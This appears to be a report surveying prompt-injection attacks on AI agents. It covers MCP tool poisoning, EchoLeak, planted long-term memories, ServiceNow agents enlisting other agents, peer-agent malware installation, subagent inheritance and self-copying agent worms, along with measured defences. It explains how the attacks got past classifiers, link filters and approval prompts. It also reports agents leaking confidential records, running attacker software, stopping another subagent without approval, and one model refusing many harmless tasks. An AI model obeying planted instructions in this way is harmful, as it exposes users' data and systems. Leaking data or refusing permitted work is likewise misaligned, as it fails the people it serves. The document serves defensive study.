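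Shaikh and Montaruli reported to the maintainers of MCP's software development kit that servers can make changes after approval. The maintainers rejected the report, replying that the host's review of tool calls protects users and that a notification under the attacker's control would not. A dishonest server can indeed fail to announce a change, but a hash comparison does not rely on an announcement, and the WhatsApp dialog shows how a review of tool calls can fail.

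Vendors also rejected the researchers' four other reports. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. This argument is reasonable for postmark-mcp, which users had trusted to send their mail, but weaker for the WhatsApp case, where the user had trusted the malicious server only to provide a daily fact.

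Signed tool definitions let a host check who wrote a description and whether anyone else has altered it. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, survey such proposals, including the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) proposes a related extension, AttestMCP, which would add checks on servers' capabilities and the authenticity of messages. A signature would expose an intruder who tampered with an honest server's description, but not a dishonest author. The WhatsApp attacker could have signed both versions of the description, and the developer of postmark-mcp could have left a signed description untouched while changing the code behind it. A signature on the whole package would have covered the code, but it would have helped only users who knew to check that the signer was Postmark.

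A registry can make that check for everyone. According to Gaire and colleagues, abuse pushed package registries such as npm and Python's PyPI towards stronger signing and publisher verification, but those measures did not keep postmark-mcp off npm. Li and Gao also found weak ownership checks in MCP registries, and some setup examples on one of them, mcp.so, exposed server owners' access tokens.

A company can keep its own list of approved servers. The NSA recommends using a registry service for this, choosing maintained projects, and auditing code strictly. Such an audit could have found the extra line in postmark-mcp. It could also have found the second description in the WhatsApp demonstration, if the auditors read the server's code and not just its tool list.

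Remote servers are harder to check. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 76 of them, and 63 required a login before showing their tools. Seven showed their tools without one, and a scanner found nothing wrong with those. Logins keep strangers out of a server, but they also prevent an outside registry without an account from scanning its tool descriptions.

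Scanning can miss attacks even when the text is available. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. It missed descriptions that presented the instruction as a company policy or used another language, and it could not catch attacks that arrived in a tool's results.

Running the fact server and the WhatsApp server in separate sessions would have stopped the attack, even if nobody had recognised the malicious text. The false rules would never have entered the context window of an agent that could send messages. However, the user could not have sent a friend the fact of the day in one request. Separation would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which needed no other server to steal the mail.

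## EchoLeak and commands hidden in documents and email

An agent can read a stranger's text alongside private files even if its user has never connected an MCP server. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, searches a company's mail and documents when an employee asks it a question. In June 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at the security firm Aim Security, disclosed a flaw that let an outsider steal data through this search by sending one email. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

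### How an unopened email got into the context window

Before Copilot's model answers a question, a retrieval system finds passages that seem relevant and adds them to the context window. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the system searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to what it searches by sending an email.

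The malicious email could therefore sit unread until the employee asked a question that the search system matched to it. Aim Labs wrote its test email to seem relevant to a range of common workplace questions. Once the system retrieved the email, its text was in the same context window as the internal documents found for that question.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email, follow a link or approve anything, although the victim does have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, says Copilot scans mail in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account, Copilot reads the email only when a user's question brings it up.

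The attacker could obtain anything in the context window. Ravia lists the chat history, the files and messages that Copilot had retrieved, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. One answer would therefore not expose the whole mailbox. But the employee's question determined what Copilot retrieved, so a question about a planned merger could have exposed the merger documents.

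Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source lead the model to use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem.

### Why no click was needed

The planted instructions led the model to include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's web address. A chat window loads images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data out. The approval prompts discussed in the GitHub case would not have helped, because Copilot was only answering a question and made no tool call that a user could have refused.

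Aim Labs got past four of Microsoft's protections. A classifier that screens incoming text for planted instructions did not flag the email. A filter that removes outside links from answers missed some kinds of link. A browser rule allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft service that could pass a request on to another site. Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, but the researchers got it to leave out the email, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

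Earlier demonstrations required the user to direct a chatbot to a malicious page, or strictly limited what could leak. Ravia argues that EchoLeak was the first demonstration in a widely used product without either limitation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Both ratings are based on an attack that requires no account and no action by the victim.

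### Microsoft's fix

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), dates the completed fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss considered five months very long for such a fix and attributed the delay partly to the novelty of the problem, because Microsoft's teams first had to learn about it.

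Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. Microsoft also said in its advisory that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Labs knew of no victims either. But Ravia thinks most organisations with Copilot were probably at risk until the fix, because administrators had no setting that could have blocked the attack.

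Settings could still have reduced the amount of data at risk. Microsoft's defences against indirect prompt injection include sensitivity labels, which a company can attach to files, and a policy that stops Copilot from summarising files with certain labels (Microsoft, 2025). Files that Copilot could not use would have stayed out of the attacker's reach, but employees would have had to read and summarise those files themselves.

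### The page a person sees and the text a parser extracts

The same problem affects files that users upload. A person sees the displayed page, but an agent often reads text that a program called a parser has extracted from the file. A parser may ignore colour, size and position, so white letters on a white background can come out as ordinary text. Microsoft's account also mentions non-printing characters, like those that GitHub's server now filters out of issues. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) adds instructions hidden in metadata fields and images. An employee could therefore check a supplier's PDF carefully before uploading it and still miss hidden instructions.

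The organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions on a large scale to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway. They put the instructions in the submitted PDFs to subtly influence any review that a model wrote. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains the method. The Transmitter reported that the organisers identified hundreds of reviewers this way and rejected just under 500 papers over violations of the policy. The organisers also removed the offending reviews. These figures show that many people passed a document to a model and submitted the result without noticing, or without removing, what the hidden text had added. They don't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many reviewers used a model without leaving the telltale signs.

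A company could compare the visible page with the extracted text and flag any differences. That would catch white letters, but it would also flag harmless material such as image descriptions for blind readers. It would not have caught EchoLeak, because the email did not need invisible text. Reddy and Gujral say its instructions were disguised as normal business content, and Microsoft notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection.

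Hidden instructions can cause harm without any data leaving the company. In Microsoft's example, hidden text on a résumé site leads a screening tool to rank an applicant at the top. Blocking outgoing links would not prevent this, since the applicant only needs the recruiter to read the ranking.

Retrieval makes it harder to know which documents come from outside the company. Suppose an employee saves a supplier's PDF in a shared SharePoint folder. Months later, a colleague who has never heard of the supplier may ask Copilot a question and get an answer based on that file. A system that judges documents by where they are stored would treat the supplier's text as the company's own. The same confusion can arise when agents pass a document's contents along a pipeline.

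### Instructions saved in memory

In EchoLeak, the email had to be in the context window when the data leaked. Many assistants also have long-term memory, a store of notes about the user that the software can load into later conversations. If a document causes a false note to be saved there, the note can influence the assistant after the document is no longer in the context window.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied this with six models. In one example, the assistant stores a memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, which belongs to the attacker. Nothing harmful happens in that conversation. If the user asked for an export weeks later, the assistant would upload the files to that address, following what looked like the user's own preference.

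This works only if the assistant saves the false memory, the software retrieves it in a later conversation, and the model acts on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each step separately. They placed instructions in 15 kinds of documents, including news articles, legal filings and code, and ran 700 tests of whether the assistant saved the memory. The memory was meant to change how the assistant talked or what it treated as true about the user in 500 tests, and what an agent did with its tools in the other 200.

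The table shows results for assistants that write their own memories. For the last column, the researchers put false memories in the store themselves so they could test every model on the same number of cases.

| Model | Saved a false memory about conversation | Saved a false memory about agent actions | Acted on a retrieved memory in a related agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
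| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about agent actions when a document tried to plant them. But it acted on most of the false memories already in its store, which resembled any other facts about the user.

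When the later task was related to the false memory, the software retrieved it in 94% to 98% of the agent tests. When the task was unrelated, it did so in 13% to 18%, and the models then seldom acted on it. For related agent tasks, the combined success rate across all three steps ranged from 3.0% to 66.0%, depending on the model. An attacker therefore has to guess what the user will ask for later, though some requests, such as exporting a file or booking a trip, are not hard to predict.

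The surrounding software also affected the results. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude's or Gemini's software, so a developer can reduce the risk without changing the model. The researchers also tested the public web versions, where 24 of 25 attempts succeeded against both ChatGPT and Claude. They had chosen these from attacks that had already worked, so the figure confirms that the problem exists in real products but overstates how often an average attempt would succeed.

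Email can also plant false memories in an agent. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported that attacks succeeded from delivery of the false memory through its later use in 87.5% of tests on one personal agent and 71.4% on another.

Companies are already trying to influence assistants' memories, although the known cases are closer to advertising than to theft. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts in which 31 companies asked assistants to remember a firm as a trusted source, or something similar. The prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on ordinary business websites, so most customers would not have noticed them. Microsoft counted attempts, and their effect varied between assistants and over time. It warns that documents and emails can also plant memories, but the attempts it observed used links.

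Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete any they do not recognise and clear the store from time to time. Reviewing works best when the planted memory is an obvious advertisement. Users could easily mistake a false preference about file exports for something they had once mentioned. Clearing the whole store also removes the memories that made the assistant useful.

### Keeping outside text away from internal files

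Gruss told Goldman that the basic flaw in agents' design is using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". Reddy and Gujral propose separating the two, so that Copilot would answer from internal sources by default and include outside material only when the user asked for it. Copilot would then have left the EchoLeak email out of any answer about internal projects.

This remedy would have stopped the attack earliest, but it makes the assistant less useful. An account manager who asks how a negotiation is going needs the customer's emails and the internal price list together. If the manager allows both, the customer's text is back in the same context window as the prices. Separation also depends on knowing where a document came from, which is difficult with the supplier's PDF in the SharePoint folder. Reddy and Gujral assessed their remedies only in theory and did not reproduce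 the attack.

Long-term memory creates another gap because an assistant might read a supplier's document in one conversation and internal files in the next, and a false memory saved in the first could carry over to the second. A host could close this gap by not saving memories from any conversation that includes outside text, but the assistant would then also lose useful facts, such as a customer's new delivery address.

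### Limiting outgoing links

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, such as classifiers, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. A rule that blocks every image from outside addresses is deterministic because it works the same way whatever the model has read.

The guarantee covers only the routes that the rule blocks. Copilot's browser rule worked as written during EchoLeak, but it allowed requests to a service that could relay them. A year later, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another flaw in Copilot. The Next Web reported that an attacker could use it to steal emails, calendar entries and files after the victim clicked one link to a genuine Microsoft address. According to TechRadar, that attack also used a Microsoft service, this time Bing, to get past the limits on outgoing addresses.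 Microsoft said in its advisory that it has fully fixed the flaw and that users don't need to do anything.

A stricter rule leaves less room for such mistakes. In a statement quoted by the security firm Checkmarx, Google says its Gemini assistant does not display images from external addresses at all, so EchoLeak's automatic route does not apply to it. Users lose little, since few answers about company documents need an image from an outside website.

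The rule is much harder to apply to an agent that has to browse the web. In a demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to a Gmail account and sent the account an email with visually hidden text. The agent looked for sensitive data in the inbox and sent it out by visiting a web address. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. To follow the rule, the provider would have to restrict which sites the agent could visit after reading private mail, but a research agent limited to a short list of sites would be much less useful.

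### Labelling where text came from

A host can also mark outside text and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) developed this approach at Microsoft and described it in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The host can put markers around the text, insert a special character throughout it, or encode it so that it looks different from the user's request. Microsoft classifies the method as probabilistic.

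Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict version of this defence against false memories about conversation. It reduced the share that GPT-5.5 saved from 99.8% to 4.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none. But GPT-5.4 still saved 69.6% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 78.8%. When the researchers adapted the attack to the defence, GPT-5.4 saved 84.0%. A company that tested its labels on one model could therefore lose most of the protection by switching to another.

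A host also needs to label text that a link has filled into the user's message box as coming from outside, until the user has read and confirmed it. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found arrived this way, and a host that marked only documents and emails would have treated them as the user's words.

Software can use the same labels to block actions, as CaMeL and related designs do, instead of leaving the decision to the model. Even a simple record of origin would help with memory, because deleting a malicious file does not delete the false memories saved from it. If each saved memory included the name of the document the assistant was reading at the time, a company that discovered a malicious file could find and delete every memory that came from it.

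## ServiceNow's Now Assist and agents that enlist other agents

In the EchoLeak case, Copilot worked alone, so the attacker could obtain only what Copilot had retrieved. Some platforms let an agent call on other agents when it lacks a tool for a job. An instruction planted in a document can then cause those other agents to use tools that the agent reading it does not have.

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to manage support tickets, staff requests and similar work. Its AI platform, Now Assist, includes ready-made agents. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described how an instruction planted in a support ticket could lead one of these agents to enlist another.

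### From a support ticket to a confidential record

Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research, set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One, the categorising agent, reads and summarises support tickets. The other, the record agent, can read, create and update tickets and other task records. Costello also created an ordinary account that could file tickets but not read anyone else's, and used it to file one with an instruction in the description field.

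When the administrator had the categorising agent process this ticket, the agent followed the instruction. It had no tool for changing records, so the platform brought in the record agent. That agent copied text from a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

In other tests, more complex instructions led an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role. Where the system could send email, Costello could also email out the contents of records. The administrator role would extend the attack's reach the most, because the attacker could then use the system directly, without waiting for anyone to run an agent.

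AppOmni gave no success rates. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident, and found no outside testing of ServiceNow's agents. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced a product that blocks such attacks on Now Assist, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But ServiceNow has confirmed the behaviour AppOmni reported.

### Why the agents could find each other

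AppOmni lists three conditions for agent discovery, and Now Assist met all of them by default. The language model must support discovery, as both available models did. The agents must belong to the same team, and the platform automatically groups agents that a customer publishes to the same chat assistant. Each agent must also be marked as discoverable, which the platform does at publication.

Two background components handle the rest. The ReAct Engine manages the task and delegates parts of it to agents. When it needs another agent, the Orchestrator searches the team for the most suitable one. (The name is confusing, because the ReAct Engine does most of what people usually mean by an orchestrator.)

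According to AppOmni, most users and even administrators do not know these components exist. Someone who publishes a summarising agent alongside a record agent may therefore not realise that text the summarising agent reads can now trigger changes by the record agent. The summarising agent's settings look the same as before.

### Whose authority the record agent used

By default, a Now Assist agent runs as the person who started the interaction, with that person's roles. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that this identity passes down a chain of components, and that before each component runs, the platform checks whether the identity used by the component directly above has permission to start it.

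In the ticket test, both agents therefore acted as the administrator. Press reports described the record agent as more powerful. It had more powerful tools, but no more authority than the categorising agent. The attack needed the administrator's access to the confidential ticket and the record agent's ability to write. The attacker had neither and used the two agents to get both, which makes this another example of the confused deputy problem. Every access check correctly allowed the agents to do what an administrator was permitted to do.

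If a junior employee had asked an agent to categorise the same ticket, the agents would have had only that employee's access, so the attacker's chances depended on who happened to process the ticket.

A customer can instead give an agent its own fixed identity with narrow roles. But ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* recommends this mainly for agents that need more access than their users have. A planted instruction could then make the agent misuse that extra access, even when a junior employee started it.

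### ServiceNow's position and the available settings

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it. Costello likewise told The Hacker News (2025) that "this isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings.

AppOmni found another flaw in ServiceNow's AI platform that could have let someone without an account act as a legitimate user, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. ServiceNow patched most of the systems it hosts on 30 October 2025 and knew of no attack before then. A patch could fix that flaw without taking anything away from customers, whereas removing discovery would also stop agents from cooperating on legitimate tasks.

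ServiceNow has a point that customers could have prevented the ticket attack with existing settings. But this is a less convincing defence of the defaults, because customers had to know that agents were grouped into teams automatically before they could think of separating them. The table shows what the main settings would have changed.

| Setting | What happens by default | Effect on the ticket test |
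|---|---|---|
| Supervised mode, in which a person approves a tool's action | The customer chooses a mode for each tool | The administrator could have refused to let the agent copy the text |
| Separate teams | Agents in one chat assistant share a team | The categorising agent could not have found the record agent |
| Role filtering, which limits the roles an agent takes from its user | The agent's builder has to choose the permitted roles | Could have blocked the grant of the administrator role, but not the copying if the agent could still read the confidential ticket |
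| Rules on who may start an agent | New systems deny access unless a rule allows it; upgraded systems have to opt in | None, because the administrator had permission |

AppOmni says these attacks work only when tools run without approval, and recommends supervised mode for any tool that can change records or send email. An administrator who had only asked an agent to categorise a ticket would probably notice a request to copy text into it from another ticket. But supervised mode also requires approval for every legitimate update. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists a property, off by default, that overrides supervised mode and lets workflows run unattended.

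Separating agents into teams avoids the extra approvals, but a planted instruction can still misuse any tool within the team. Separation also prevents useful cooperation that nobody planned, which is the main attraction of discovery. Customers can turn off agents in the chat assistant, which will still answer questions without them.

ServiceNow warns that customers often mistake rules on starting an agent, like the one in the last row of the table, for limits on what the agent can do. Denying access by default keeps unauthorised people from starting agents, but the attacker in the ticket test didn't need to start one.

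### A command that comes from another agent

The ticket test does not show whether the record agent would have obeyed the same instruction if it had read the ticket itself. In *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) compared how models responded when different sources gave them a malicious command to install software that let the attacker control the computer remotely. They counted an attack as successful only if the software ran and connected to their machine.

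The researchers built agents with two common software libraries, LangChain and LangGraph, and tested three ways of delivering the command. In the direct test, they put it in the agent's prompt. In the document test, they hid it in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent user's question. In the peer test, an agent that had retrieved the file passed the command to another agent that could use the computer's command line. All the agents had standing instructions to work securely.

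The results differ greatly between versions of the paper. The percentages below are shares of models that ran the malware, not shares of attempts.

| Version | Models | Direct | Document | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 17 | 41.2% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Current | 18 | 94.4% | 83.3% | 100% |

The earlier version reports one result per model for each route. For the current version, the researchers tried six prompts per route and counted a model as vulnerable if any of them succeeded, which made each model more likely to be counted as vulnerable. They also added GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and dropped a small Llama 3 model. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model that resisted all three routes in the earlier version, but in the current one at least one prompt succeeded against it by each route.

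The earlier version also contains the stray figures 46.2%, 69.2% and 84.6%. These match 6, 9 and 11 out of 13 models, so they probably come from a smaller test.

Lupinacci and colleagues claim that models which refuse a direct command will carry it out for another agent. In the earlier version of their paper, eight models did this. In the current version, only Llama 4 refused every direct prompt but obeyed a peer agent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 refused every document but obeyed a peer. The number of successful prompts is more informative than these all-or-nothing counts.

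| Model | Direct, out of 6 | Document, out of 6 | Peer, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Across all 18 models, about 74% of direct prompts, 58% of document prompts and 81% of peer prompts succeeded. The average gap between direct and peer prompts is modest. It is largest for models that were otherwise cautious, such as the two Claude models. GPT-4o mini ran the malware regardless of the source.

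The researchers attribute the gap to models' trust in other agents, but the peer test differed in two other ways. The receiving agent was told in its standing instructions that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations. It also received the command without the suspicious sentences that had surrounded it in the document. Either difference could have made the command look like routine work. The experiment shows that handing a command to another agent can get past a model's caution, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from trust in a peer.

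The loss of context would matter in a real system too, because an agent that receives only a short request cannot see the oddities in the original document that might have revealed the attack.

Limiting the receiving agent's tools stopped only the peer attack. For three selected models, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool for `ping`, a program that checks whether a network address responds. The receiving agents passed the tool only the address, and the peer attack failed on all three models. The direct and document attacks still worked because the tool also ran extra commands that arrived with the address. A developer can fix this ordinary programming flaw by making the tool accept only an address.

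The peer attack again succeeded on all three models when the tool used a more flexible program that could start other commands. A developer who wants to limit the damage an attack can do therefore has to check everything a tool's underlying program can do, including options the agent's task never requires.

### What subagents inherit

Discovery connects agents that a customer has already set up. Many agent programs also create subagents, new agents that take over part of a task. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examines what subagents receive from their parent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. The paper assumes that an attacker has already compromised one agent and studies how the damage could spread.

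OpenClaw gave conversational subagents a copy of the parent agent's whole working state, including its chat history and tool settings. In one test, the researchers told the parent agent to read out a particular file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they used the word in a message to the subagent, it read out the file, although they had given that rule only to the parent agent.

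The rule in this test came from the agent's owner, and an owner may well want subagents to follow such preferences. But a planted instruction would spread in the same way. In Cai and colleagues' set notation, the subagent's memory, *m(b)*, should contain only the part of the parent's memory, *m(a)*, that the subagent is meant to have, but full copying makes the two equal. If every new agent gets a full copy, one instruction in the main agent's memory reaches all its subagents, their subagents and so on. A subagent created for a single task receives the instruction only if the parent includes it in the starting prompt.

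By default, subagents also had access to all of OpenClaw's tools except four for managing sessions, whatever their job. The researchers had enabled the command line, and a subagent whose starting prompt had nothing to do with running commands used it to run a disguised program. The subagent then set the program to start at every login, so the compromise would have outlasted the agent.

Deleting a planted instruction from the main agent does not remove it from subagents that are already running, because each works from the copy it received when it was created. A user who discovers the attack would have to stop or correct every subagent separately. Even without an attack, if the user withdraws a permission after the main agent has created a subagent, the subagent may continue to act on it.

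One subagent could also stop another. The researchers created one to report the price of bitcoin every half hour and another to update the price every ten seconds. When they asked the reporting subagent to end the other's task, it did so without the main agent's approval. An attacker could use this to remove a subagent that monitored the others for suspicious behaviour.

Cai and colleagues reproduced these problems with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek V3.2, but did not report success rates. They conclude that the weakness lies in the framework and that changing the model would not meaningfully improve security. This is convincing for inherited memory, because OpenClaw copies the text before the subagent's model reads anything. It is less certain for stopping another subagent, because a more cautious model might refuse to do it.

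Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, did better. They create subagents only for specific tasks and start each with a prompt written for its role, so less of the parent's memory carries over. They also have no conversational subagents that could stop others. Neither framework enforces role-based limits on tools, although Hermes asks the user to confirm certain critical commands. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to missing features and expect the risk to grow as the frameworks add them.

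They propose a registry that would fix a subagent's tools when its parent creates it and never give it a tool the parent lacks. A filter would pass on only the memories the subagent's role requires, and running subagents could see in a shared log which memories the parent had withdrawn. Under this design, the subagent that told jokes would have received neither the popcorn rule nor the command line.

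The filter depends on correct labels for each piece of memory, and the researchers leave the labelling to future work. It would also be harder to apply to a subagent that has to finish a long report than to one that tells jokes, because the first might need most of the earlier conversation, including the document with the planted instruction.

### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted instruction can spread further if it also gets the agent to repeat it in text that other agents will read. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, and two studies demonstrated it in 2024. According to McHugh and colleagues, Morris II spread through email assistants and the documents they retrieved, while Prompt Infection spread through messages between agents. The Prompt Infection paper proposed tagging AI-generated text so that later agents would not follow untrusted instructions in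 it. Lupinacci and colleagues consider such tags insufficient on their own.

A newer test, *AgentWorm* (2026), used a widely deployed framework with five language models. In a controlled environment, an instruction sent in one message changed an agent's core configuration, survived restarts and spread to every new agent that the compromised one encountered. *AgentWorm* also examined public configurations of the framework and found that none had enabled the controls that could have broken this cycle. The paper appeared in March, so it does not cover the newest models.

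In May 2026, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* reported an attack that spread between different agent frameworks through stored files, without any user action. It also found that reading a file can be more dangerous than writing one. Traditional protections against tampering focus on who can change a file, but an attacker can compromise an agent that only reads one.

There is still little evidence on attacks that persist in networks of agents. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) classified 116 papers by the part of the system they studied and how long the threat lasted. Only 9 of the 144 classifications concerned the longest-lasting threats to agent networks, their supply chains or their governance. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested threats that persist across sessions. The exact count is uncertain because only Chu classified the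 papers. Even so, there is little basis for estimating how often a self-copying instruction would succeed outside a laboratory.

A host can still make such instructions less durable by preventing agents from editing their own configuration, though users would then have to make legitimate changes themselves. Limits on repeated actions may also slow the spread. By default, ServiceNow aborts new runs of a task after 50 matching runs have created records within 15 minutes. The limit is meant to catch accidental loops, but it could also interrupt an instruction that copies itself quickly from ticket to ticket.

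## One poisoned document in a six-agent financial pipeline

The tests on Now Assist and OpenClaw showed that one compromised agent can draw in others, but the researchers published no success rates. Paul and Nandy (2026) quantified this risk in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop. They attacked a pipeline of six agents that analyses company documents and measured how much four defences helped.

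### Six agents and 14 routes of attack

The pipeline has six agents and processes filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the reports that listed companies must publish. The retrieval agent reads the filings, the code agent runs calculations, and the analysis agent works with database records. The compliance agent checks results against regulations, the output agent writes up the results, and the sixth agent is the orchestrator.

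Each filing brings text written by outsiders into the pipeline. In the paper's opening example, planted text in a tool's response leads the compliance agent to approve requests it should refuse. The orchestrator trusts the compliance agent and passes the approval on without a second check. The paper gives no figure for how often this whole sequence occurred in testing.

The attacker in the experiment controlled text that at least one agent read, but did not control any of the agents. Paul and Nandy defined 14 routes of attack and prepared 50 attempts for each. An attempt succeeded if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted role, such as by leaking data or skipping a compliance check. The agents had standing instructions to reject unauthorised requests.

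| Category | Route | Agent attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | User input that overrides instructions | Orchestrator | 22% |
| Direct | User input that imitates a system message | Orchestrator | 18% |
| Direct | User input that redefines the task | Orchestrator | 16% |
| Tool output | Retrieved document | Retrieval | 48% |
| Tool output | Response from an outside service | Code | 44% |
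| Tool output | Unexpected fields in a tool's output | Analysis | 38% |
| Tool output | Tool description | Orchestrator, code | 42% |
| Between agents | Instructions in a compromised agent's output | Any | 36% |
| Between agents | Long output that crowds out the receiver's instructions | Orchestrator | 28% |
| Between agents | Output that imitates a system message | Any | 34% |
| Between agents | Requests to agents outside the planned sequence | Orchestrator | 26% |
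| Through the orchestrator | Work sent to the wrong agent | Orchestrator | 32% |
| Through the orchestrator | Corruption of the combined result | Orchestrator | 28% |
| Through the orchestrator | A compromised job that does not stop | Orchestrator | 24% |

The average success rate was 19% for direct attacks, 43% for tool output, 31% between agents and 28% through the orchestrator. Poisoned documents had the highest rate of any route. Paul and Nandy explain that the retrieval and code agents read varied outside text, where an instruction blends in with legitimate data. They consider attacks through the orchestrator the most damaging, despite their lower success rate, because compromising that one agent makes the whole pipeline fail.

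Four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. The orchestrator was the most exposed. The paper's table lists it as a target in nine routes, although the text gives the number as eight.

### Older models and a fixed set of attempts

Paul and Nandy ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024. For each route, they reported only the highest of the three models' rates, so a pipeline running on any one model may have been safer than the table suggests. Choosing the highest also inflates the figure by chance. If all three models had a true rate of 30%, the highest of three results from 50 attempts each would average about 35%.

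Some newer models resist these attacks much better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 test cases per model on systems with an orchestrator and specialised subagents. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These attacks were also a fixed set, and the researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result does not show that it would resist stronger ones. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the same test environment, so some of its resistance may come from a general tendency to refuse tasks.

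The fixed set of attempts probably makes Paul and Nandy's defences look better than they are. When attempts failed in early rounds, the researchers reworked them to get past the agents' standing instructions. The paper describes no such reworking against the four defences, so the attacks were apparently tuned only to the undefended pipeline. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that adaptive attackers may do better, and cite a review of 78 studies in which such attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences.

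The rates also apply to single agents. The 48% rate for poisoned documents measures how often the retrieval agent stepped outside its role, not how often a false statement reached the finished analysis.

### The four defences

Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a provenance record to every message between agents. The record lists the agent that wrote the message, the task it belongs to and the agents that contributed earlier. The receiving agent verifies the signature and sets unsigned messages aside.

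Boundary checks compare all text that enters or leaves an agent with the expected format and enforce a maximum length. A small classifier also checks for text that contains instructions instead of information.

Scoped tool access applies least privilege to each role. The retrieval agent can search documents but not run code, and the code agent can run calculations but not open compliance databases. The infrastructure enforces these limits, so they hold even if a planted instruction has taken over an agent.

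Anomaly detection compares the agents' messages with a map of the expected ones. A separate monitoring agent, which can read messages but not change them, flags unexpected recipients, unusual volumes and steps in the wrong order.

| Defence | Direct | Tool output | Between agents | Through the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
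| Boundary checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Scoped tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
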